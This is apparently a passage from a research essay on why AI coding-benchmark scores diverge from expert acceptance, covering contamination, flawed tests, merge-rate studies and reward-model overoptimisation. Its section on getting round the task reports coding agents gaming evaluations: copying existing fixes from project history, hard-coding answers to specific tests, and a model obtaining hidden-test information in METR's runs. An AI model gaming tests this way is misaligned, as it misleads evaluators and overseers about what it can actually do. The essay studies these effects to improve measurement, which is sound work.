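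Instructions only help if the agent reads and follows them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a study of projects' rules for AI contributions. Agents that got no reminder opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs. The paper also describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Agents complied 88.3% of the time with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. If those were the chances of following each of four unrelated rules, an agent would follow all four 61% of the time with the checks and 20% without them.

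Experiments on whether instruction files improve the final result have had mixed outcomes. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites one in which files written by developers slightly raised the rate of solved tasks, files written by a language model slightly lowered it, and costs rose by about 20%. Success in such experiments usually means passing hidden tests, as it does in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*. A file that led an agent to write good documentation would not change the success rate, even if maintainers accepted far more of the agent's work.

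Each FrontierCode prompt includes the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, so agents' failures on those points can't come from a lack of information. The LOG_WARNING blocker is less clear, because the prompt requires the new function in every warning but the guidelines don't cover how to write a warning that spans several lines.

Some rules are not written down until an expert rejects a patch for breaking them. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the request, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a rule that only a specialist knows. It proposes recording each such rejection in the project, with the reason and a test. Reviewers already make many of these corrections. Most pull requests from Claude Code are merged, but nearly half of those need human revision first, according to research cited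 in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). If the reason for a correction is recorded only in the conversation, the next agent can make the same mistake and pass the same tests.

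## Ways a score can rise without better work

A benchmark score can rise without the work getting better. The agent may have seen the answers in training, the tests may reward something other than a good fix, or the agent may find a way to pass without doing the task. These are all sources of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't come from the skill being measured, and any of them could grow as models improve.

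### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its tasks come from popular open-source projects, and developers train models on those projects' code, which already includes the merged fixes.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from training. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. For example, given only the ID of a Django task about usernames with a stray line break, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected search pattern. GPT-5 knew the reference fixes and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for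 hints. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how often this happened, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much training on benchmark questions and answers can raise a score. It trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 ordinary examples, and a second copy on a mixture of ordinary examples and six mathematics and science benchmarks, each repeated three times. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, reached 61.2% without seeing the answers.

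Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated how much prior exposure to the fixes raises scores on SWE-bench Verified. They recalculated each model's score after removing tasks where the model had probably trained on the project and the human fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. Scores fell by 42.5% of their original value for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for the best system from 2025. That system resolved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%). Among tasks that take a person one to four hours, scores for each of the top ten systems fell by more than 20%, although at most 25 such tasks remained. The remaining tasks may also differ in other ways. For instance, a fix that a project has since rewritten may have been hard to get right.

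Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models rely less on memory, while OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. Both could be right, because four points is small compared with the rise from 2% to 80.9% since 2023, but large compared with the six points the top score gained in the six months before OpenAI's audit. By then, many of the unsolved tasks were hard or flawed, and memory helps most with those.

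Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap that METR measured. A remembered fix is usually good code, since maintainers merged the original, so it can raise both the test score and the acceptance rate. The inflation shows up on new issues, where the model has no fix to remember and both rates fall. Newer benchmarks may be less contaminated. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions to refactoring tasks with the reference solutions and found them too different to have been recalled word for word.

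### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark. The rate of serious flaws among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because o3 could usually solve them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A task for the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks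 had other faults.

Flaws like these lower the score of an agent that works only from the issue, but they don't hinder one that remembers the original fix. One Django task requires a new parameter named edit_only, which the problem statement doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, so memory could have added up to six points to GPT-5.2's score, though OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 solutions to memory.

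Suppose two agents can each write a good fix for 75 of 100 tasks, but 16 of the tasks have a requirement that nobody could guess. If those 16 are otherwise no harder than the rest, an agent that remembers none of their fixes passes 75% of the other 84, or 63 tasks. An agent that remembers the fixes for 8 of the 16 passes 71. The scores differ by eight points even though the agents would be equally useful on new work.

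After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then examined that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

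The top model's score of 80.3% is hard to reach honestly on such a benchmark. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. Some of those were easy to pass because their tests checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even if the model passed every one of these, at least five points came from tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. The agents' figures, 27.4% of tasks broken and 4.1% with tests that checked too little, leave at least 3.6 points. The model could have earned those points by guessing luckily, remembering the fix or finding it somewhere.

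In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. Readers can use their categories to separate faults that lower scores from faults that raise them.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 247 | Lowers it |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Lowers it |
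| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Raises it |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Raises it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by about seven to one. Many repairs in the top row only changed which tests the grader runs, but the ratio is still nearly three to one without that row. On balance, mistakes in the tests lower scores towards, or even below, the rate at which experts would accept the work.

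In contrast, the 34 tasks with weak tests can raise scores by accepting code that doesn't work. In one, the agent had to add a cache, which stores results for later use, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or found anything would pass. Weak tests probably let through some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for not fixing the issue.

### Getting round the task

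*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the intended task. For example, SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the existing fix. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

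How often an agent copies is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks itself. Similarly, Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

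Jain also ran several models on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without the restrictions.

| Model (highest effort setting tested) | Standard score | Restricted score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

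From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by almost 15 points and the restricted score by 6, so about 60% of the apparent progress came from access to existing fixes. The gap between the two scores didn't grow across the GPT models, so it doesn't always widen as models get stronger. The restrictions could have blocked some legitimate research, which would exaggerate the gap. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the most inflated score in the study, by 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

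Looking up a fix is sometimes reasonable. An engineer would be foolish to ignore an existing solution, and a maintainer might merge it. But if someone reads the score as a measure of the ability to fix new bugs, looked-up fixes add irrelevant variance to it. Tampering with the grader is worse, because an agent can then pass without producing any usable work.

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs.

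| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have. The first assumption was often untrue of the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, as The Decoder notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears either behind it or far ahead, depending on the rule used. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before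 publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

On public leaderboards, the people who submit an agent can also inflate its score. Some submitters to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had extended the time limits or stored solutions inside their agent. Under the benchmark's updated rules, an attempt scores zero if the model hacks the task, and the whole submission is removed if the submitter cheats. An AI judge now checks every passing attempt, and submitters can contest its findings.

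Unfair tests can also encourage hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Nine of the problems were unfair because their tests rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to specific tests into its code in 1 of the 145 fair problems and 4 of the 9 unfair ones. Claude Code did so in 3 fair and 3 unfair problems, and Google's Gemini CLI in no fair and 2 unfair problems. The unfair problems are few, but the difference in rates is very large.

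Gabor and colleagues also tested a wider range of models and found no significant trend in hacking over time, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. That decline seems to contradict Jain's finding that inflation grew from one Anthropic model to the next. But the two studies gave models different opportunities to cheat, and the problems in *EvilGenie* stayed the same as the models improved. A model has little reason to cheat on a problem it can solve, so the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

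### Why pressure on a proxy widens the gap

Developers use scores to decide which version of a model to keep and, often, to train the next one. Selecting this way makes scores overstate quality even when the only error is random noise. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and a developer tries many versions of an agent. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, a version that scores 10 points above the mean is on average only 8 points better, and one that scores 20 points above it is 16 points better. The shortfall grows as the developer selects for higher scores. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot make the work worse.

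Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising harder for a score can raise it without improving the work. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller *reward models* to imitate its preferences and used these as the proxy. They then optimised a language model against the proxy, either by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, or by training the language model to earn high proxy scores.

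Let d measure how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from where they began. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) When the researchers kept the best of many answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and back to zero at d = 5. The proxy score meanwhile keeps rising. If it rose in step with d, the gap would be 0.2d², or 1.25 at the peak and 5 at the point where all the real improvement has gone. Training against the proxy produced a curve of a slightly different shape, with the same rise and fall.

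Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes in 2022, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned that their formulas might break down once models could.

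*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same basic curve in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much preference data helps. In their model, the real improvement grows roughly in proportion to d until d² reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Beyond that point, more optimisation doesn't help. More data raises the limit very slowly, because doubling the achievable improvement means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 comparisons to 100 million. Their formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but that was again a model used in place of people.

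For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). It has 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agent can run and hidden tests that combine the same features. In a database task, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, so the differences between them appeared in the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but never zero. Longer searches for a better solution did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

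The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code, though with a lot of scatter. This could keep the gap open as models improve, because people give stronger models longer jobs. Some of the gap is probably ordinary failure, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. An agent can build two features and get their interaction wrong without trying to game the tests.

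Selecting agents by score does not always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote agents and kept the versions with better grades. On 38 held-out cases, hacking declined from earlier agents to later ones, although this selection could easily have spread it. The system used separate signals for improving the agents' work and for choosing among the agents, which may have helped, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

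### Score inflation in schools

Schools faced the same problem in the 1990s, when Kentucky held them accountable for results on a new state test, KIRIS. Scores rose quickly. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every content area in elementary, middle and high schools.

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined how much of the rise in Kentucky's state test scores was real. They compared the state results with those from a national test that carried no consequences for the schools. If pupils had become better at reading and mathematics, they should have improved on both tests, but the gains were larger on the state test. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and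 colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Some of the improvement was real, however. Kentucky's fourth-graders did better in the national reading test in 1998 than in 1994. Critics suspected that the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities, but Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a reanalysis still found the gain statistically significant. The size of the gap between high-stakes and low-stakes trends also depends on the pass marks and scales used to compare the tests. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) tried to avoid this problem in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*. The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* questions whether high stakes alone cause inflation, and argues that if they did, the evidence should show more of it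 in the grades closest to an important exam.

A private benchmark of new tasks can show how much of an agent's gain on a public benchmark carries over to other tasks, as the national test did for Kentucky's gains. If a model's score rises by 15 points on the public benchmark but only 6 on comparable new tasks, the other 9 points are probably specific to the public benchmark.

### Repairing the graders

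Score inflation doesn't have to keep growing, because people also fix the graders. Dan and colleagues hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro. They kept a correction to a task's instructions only if another engineer, who had never seen the original, solved the task from the new text alone and passed the hidden tests. The revised benchmark blocks internet access and grades each patch in a clean copy of the project, where changes outside the patch have no effect. Claude Opus 5 has the best score on the 642 remaining tasks, at 99.4%. High scores on SWE-bench Pro were therefore not just a product of leaked answers.

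Better models make the repairs easier. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, AI investigators could run the tests, inspect the project and compare several failed attempts. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories the investigators assigned in 74% of cases. Some designers now look for loopholes before they release a benchmark. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) attacked its own graders during development and uses altered versions of public tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the published answers. FrontierCode took similar precautions.

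A stronger model can find a fault in a grader that no earlier model reached, so a grader that was sound last year may need work again. Repairing a grader can make the score more accurate but widen the gap between the score and expert acceptance. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and experts would accept 45. The tests pass 60 patches but wrongly fail 10 of the 45 good ones. The score is then 15 points above the expert acceptance rate, and experts accept 35 of the 60 passing patches, or 58%. If the tests are repaired so that those 10 also pass, the gap grows to 25 points, but experts now accept 45 of the 70 passing patches, or 64%.

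## Whether expert acceptance is a stable yardstick

The gap between benchmark scores and expert acceptance depends on both numbers, and acceptance can change even when the work doesn't. Personnel psychologists have the same difficulty when they check a hiring test against a criterion, which is a record of how well people later did the job. Sales figures, for example, leave out whether a salesperson helps colleagues, and they depend partly on the person's territory. James Austin and Peter Villanova's 1992 review traced the history of this *criterion problem* back to 1917. A criterion is *deficient* if it misses part of what matters and *contaminated* if it includes something that doesn't. Messick described the same two faults in tests.

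A maintainer's decision to merge code is an imperfect measure of the code's quality. The maintainer decides before anyone has relied on the code or had to change it, so the decision misses what people would learn from using and maintaining it. The decision also depends on whether a maintainer has time to look and whether somebody else has already fixed the bug, neither of which reflects the code's quality.

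### Merge rates in live projects

In METR's controlled review, maintainers accepted fewer than 40% of the patches that had passed their tests. Agents seem to do much better in live projects. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects by August 2025. Maintainers had merged 71% of them. The data come from AIDev, a public collection that most of the other studies of live projects described here also use, so their results are not independent.

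The table gives each agent's merge rate. The last column shows how often a reviewer asked for changes or made them before merging. It comes from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 364 merged pull requests from a more popular subset of the projects.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate | Merges with visible help from a reviewer (sample) |
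|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 1 of 167 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 1 of 33 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 0 of 8 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 25 of 107 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 29 of 49 |

These rates don't refute METR's finding. METR's agents all attempted the same issues, and each had one try. In a live project, a developer decides which jobs to give an agent and can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Many of the jobs also produce changes that are easy to accept. Maintainers merged 84% of the documentation changes but only 64% of the bug fixes and 55% of the performance improvements.

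The mix of task types doesn't explain the differences between agents. If Copilot had kept its own merge rate on each type of task but received Codex's mix, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. Codex's tasks may have been easier within each type, which the labels wouldn't show.

Agents in live projects can also revise their work. In Peralta and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 59% of the Copilot pull requests they had reached a decision on. Of the 49 merged pull requests in the sample, 11 showed no sign of help from a reviewer and another 9 were unclear. If the sample is typical, maintainers merged only 13% to 24% of Copilot's pull requests as first submitted.

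Some of the unmerged pull requests were still open. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found that 22% of Copilot's bug fixes were still open, compared with only 3% of Devin's. If open fixes count as unmerged, the two agents have almost the same merge rate for bug fixes, 42% for Copilot and 43% for Devin. Excluding them raises Copilot's rate to 54% and Devin's to 44%.

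Projects also differ in how readily they accept pull requests. In the Python projects that *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* covers, maintainers merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's. A statistical model that allowed for differences between projects reversed the order, with estimates of 74% for Codex and 84% for Claude Code. The difference between these estimates is not statistically significant, but the reversal suggests that Codex's high merge rate is due in large part to projects that merge nearly everything.

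Many pull requests may have received little review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the AIDev pull requests had no recorded review, and that AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23%. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* that 98.2% of Codex pull requests had no review comments. Maintainers sometimes read code without commenting, so these figures overstate the lack of oversight. Still, a developer who merges a change a few minutes after asking Codex for it has made a very different decision from a maintainer who reviews a stranger's patch.

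A human baseline doesn't remove these influences. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that in another sample of live projects, maintainers merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Dividing the agents' rate by the human rate, as METR does, gives an adjusted rate of 92%, compared with about 55% for the test-passing patches in METR's study. The division doesn't correct for developers screening the agents' work before submitting it.

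### Rejections that aren't about the code

Light review raises the merge rate, but other factors lower it. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason each of 600 pull requests was not merged. In 38% of cases, nobody had given the pull request meaningful attention, in 23% another pull request already made the same change, and in 17% automatic builds or tests had failed. Reviewers had found the code wrong or incomplete in only about 6%.

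Alam and colleagues read 326 bug-fix pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging, and found more technical faults. The most common reason for closing them was still that another pull request had solved the problem (22%), followed by failed tests (18%) and wrong or incomplete fixes (15%).

Peralta and colleagues classified 36% of the rejections in their sample as clear failures by the agent and 31% as workflow issues, such as duplicates and inactivity. The remaining 33% had no visible explanation. Maintainers had rejected 37% of the pull requests, so clear failures made up about 13% of all pull requests. Even if every unexplained rejection was the agent's fault, the figure would be only 25%. A live merge rate therefore doesn't measure the share of usable work, and there is no reason to expect lenient merges and rejections unrelated to quality to cancel out.

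### What happens after the merge

If merge decisions are flawed, some accepted code should turn out to be faulty. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later ones that repaired them. An AI judge decided whether each later change fixed the earlier one, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Within the 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

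So acceptance seems to be a slightly weaker sign of sound code when an agent wrote it, though few merges of human or agent code needed a quick repair. Some of the repairs may have been planned work, because 70% of the fixes to agents' code came from the agent that wrote it.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, by contrast, found that agents' merged pull requests caused bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often. It traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, but this tracing is unreliable. In an earlier test of the same software, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. Errors this large could hide a modest difference between agents and people.

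Maintainers also accept code that an automatic check would flag. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 pull requests in which agents had reorganised Python code. Maintainers merged 322 of them, including 129 that added new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code quality, and 27 that added warnings from a security checker. Most of the new quality warnings were minor, such as long lines, and the same changes often removed older warnings, so the maintainers may have been right not to care. A benchmark that failed every patch with a new warning would reject much of the work these maintainers accepted.

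Another possible criterion is how long code survives before someone changes or deletes it. Earlier studies disagreed about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much the answer depends on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 defensible ways.

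Whether people changed Devin's lines more or less often than human lines depended on how the lines were weighted. People changed Devin's lines at 0.90 times the rate of human lines when every line counted equally, but at 1.19 times the rate when every pull request counted equally. One huge pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines, and hardly anyone changed them afterwards.

How the analyses estimated chance error mattered even more. Lines in one project tend to change together, for instance when somebody rewrites a file. Of 22 analyses comparing code across projects, 15 found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. When they accounted for the connection between lines in the same project, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within projects found no difference, but only 31 projects contained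 both kinds of code, so these comparisons could have missed even a large difference.

The result was more consistent for the agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot. Their code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, although many of the differences were not significant.

How long code survives unchanged is also an imperfect measure of its quality, because people rewrite good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about a quarter of later modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

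### When reviewers change their standards

Merge rates over time are just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* divided each project's period of agent activity into four equal quarters, whatever their length in months. The estimated merge rate was 65.4% in the first quarter, then 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no significant differences.

Although the average held steady, merge rates rose for new functions, user interfaces and cloud-related changes. They fell slightly for documentation and dependency updates, and sharply for tests and simulations. The paper suggests that rates rose because agents improved and developers learned how to instruct them and check their work, and that rates fell because review became stricter or the changes became harder.

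One of its examples shows how hard these causes are to separate. Early in Devin's work on a project called instructor, a reviewer had to tell it twice to leave a certain file alone. In the final quarter, the same reviewer merged another of Devin's changes with little discussion, after the change had passed 13 of 15 automatic checks. Devin may have improved, or the reviewer may have come to trust it.

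Review practices have changed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some projects now have formal policies that permit AI help but require contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

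But Agarwal and colleagues also point to a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented less. Both trends could be real if more projects start reviewing agents' work while each reviewer gradually relaxes. In Agarwal and colleagues' own results, agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

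A change in standards can hide real progress. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of an old model's test-passing patches and, by the same standards, would accept 65% of a better new model's. By the time the new model comes out, though, they have started to require that patches include useful new tests. Of every 100 passing patches from the new model, 15 that they would once have accepted lack such tests. The reviewers therefore accept 50%, and the conditional acceptance rate appears unchanged.

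| | Old standards | New standards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 38% |
| New model | 65% | 50% |

A study that reviews each model at release produces only the two 50% figures. Either complete column would show the improvement, but completing one requires reviewers to judge both models by the same standards. The 38% figure assumes that the stricter rule reduces the old model's acceptance by the same proportion as the new model's.

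The effect on the gap is larger if test scores also rise. If the old model passes 60% of tasks and the new one passes 80%, the measured gap grows from 30 to 40 points. Under the old standards, it would have shrunk from 30 to 28.

METR's mixed batches avoided this problem within its own study, but it could affect any comparison with a later one.

### When benchmarks get harder

Developers also move to harder benchmarks once models score near the top of the old ones, because those scores no longer distinguish the models. The new tasks are usually longer and have more requirements that an agent can miss, which can lower the conditional acceptance rate even as models improve.

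In this made-up example, experts accept 15 points more of the passing work on each benchmark every year, and a harder benchmark appears annually.

| Year | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – |
| 2 | 65% | 50% | – |
| 3 | 80% | 65% | 50% |

The expert acceptance rate has risen on every benchmark with more than one year of results. It is still 50% on the newest benchmark each year because people keep finding tasks on which agents fall equally short. Someone who follows only the newest benchmark may therefore wrongly conclude that the models never get closer to expert standards.

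In practice, a replacement benchmark can narrow the gap between scores and expert judgment if its graders check more of what experts care about, as FrontierCode's are meant to do. It can also lower scores without any change in the models, as FrontierCode 2.0 did. A new benchmark therefore needs its own expert review before anyone can say whether its gap is larger or smaller than the old one's.

### How to tell the changes apart

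A research group could separate these effects by repeating a review like METR's every year on the same tasks. Each round would mix the newest models' patches with a sample of patches from earlier rounds and some human patches, without telling the reviewers which were which.

Any change in the acceptance rate for the old patches would show a change in standards, because the patches are identical in both rounds. If reviewers accepted 50% of them in the first round and 38% in the next, the reviewers had become stricter. Comparing old and new models within one round would then show how much the models had improved.

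The human patches would show whether reviewers had become stricter with everyone. Suppose the acceptance rate for human work fell from 68% to 52%, about the same proportional drop as for the agents. Dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate from the same round would then give 74% for the old model in the first round (50/68) and 96% for the new model in the second (50/52). The new model would also have got 96% under the old standards (65/68). This correction fails if reviewers become stricter only about faults typical of agents, such as wordy code, because the human rate would then hardly change. Only the old agent patches would reveal the stricter standards.

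The samples would have to be fairly large. With 100 old patches, a fall from 50% to 38% is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two rounds count as independent samples. With 400, it is about 3.4. Reusing the same patches makes the comparison more precise, but reviewers might remember them. Bringing in some new reviewers each time would help. Reviewers would also need a copy of the project from the time of each original issue, as in METR's study, because a good patch for old code may no longer fit the current version.

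Keeping the tasks private would help keep their solutions out of later models' training data, but the group would still need to add new tasks from time to time. For at least one round, the same models should attempt both the old and new sets of tasks, and the same reviewers should judge the results. Any difference between the sets in that round would come from the tasks and their graders, so it could be used to link the old series to the new one.

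## The gap over time in mathematics, professional work and research

Outside software, most studies that compare automated scores with expert judgment test several models at a single point in time, without repeating the tasks later, so they show how the gap varies between fields and models better than how it changes over the years. In a few cases, though, older and newer models have attempted the same tasks.

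### Right answers with faulty proofs

Many math competition problems have a single number as the answer, which a program can compare with a stored solution. Mathematicians also care about the argument. A model might work out the first few cases, find a pattern and give the right number without proving that the pattern continues.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect without knowing which model had written it.

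The problems included 112 from a benchmark that checks only final answers. For these, the researchers kept the solutions with the right answer and had the judges check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

If the 8% and 30% are shares of each model's own accuracy, the conditional acceptance rate was about 92% for Gemini and a little over 70% for o3. Two models of about the same age had very different gaps on the same problems. A chart of only the top-scoring model over time could therefore show the gap shrinking or growing just because a different developer now had the top score.

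Noisy judging doesn't explain o3's result. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

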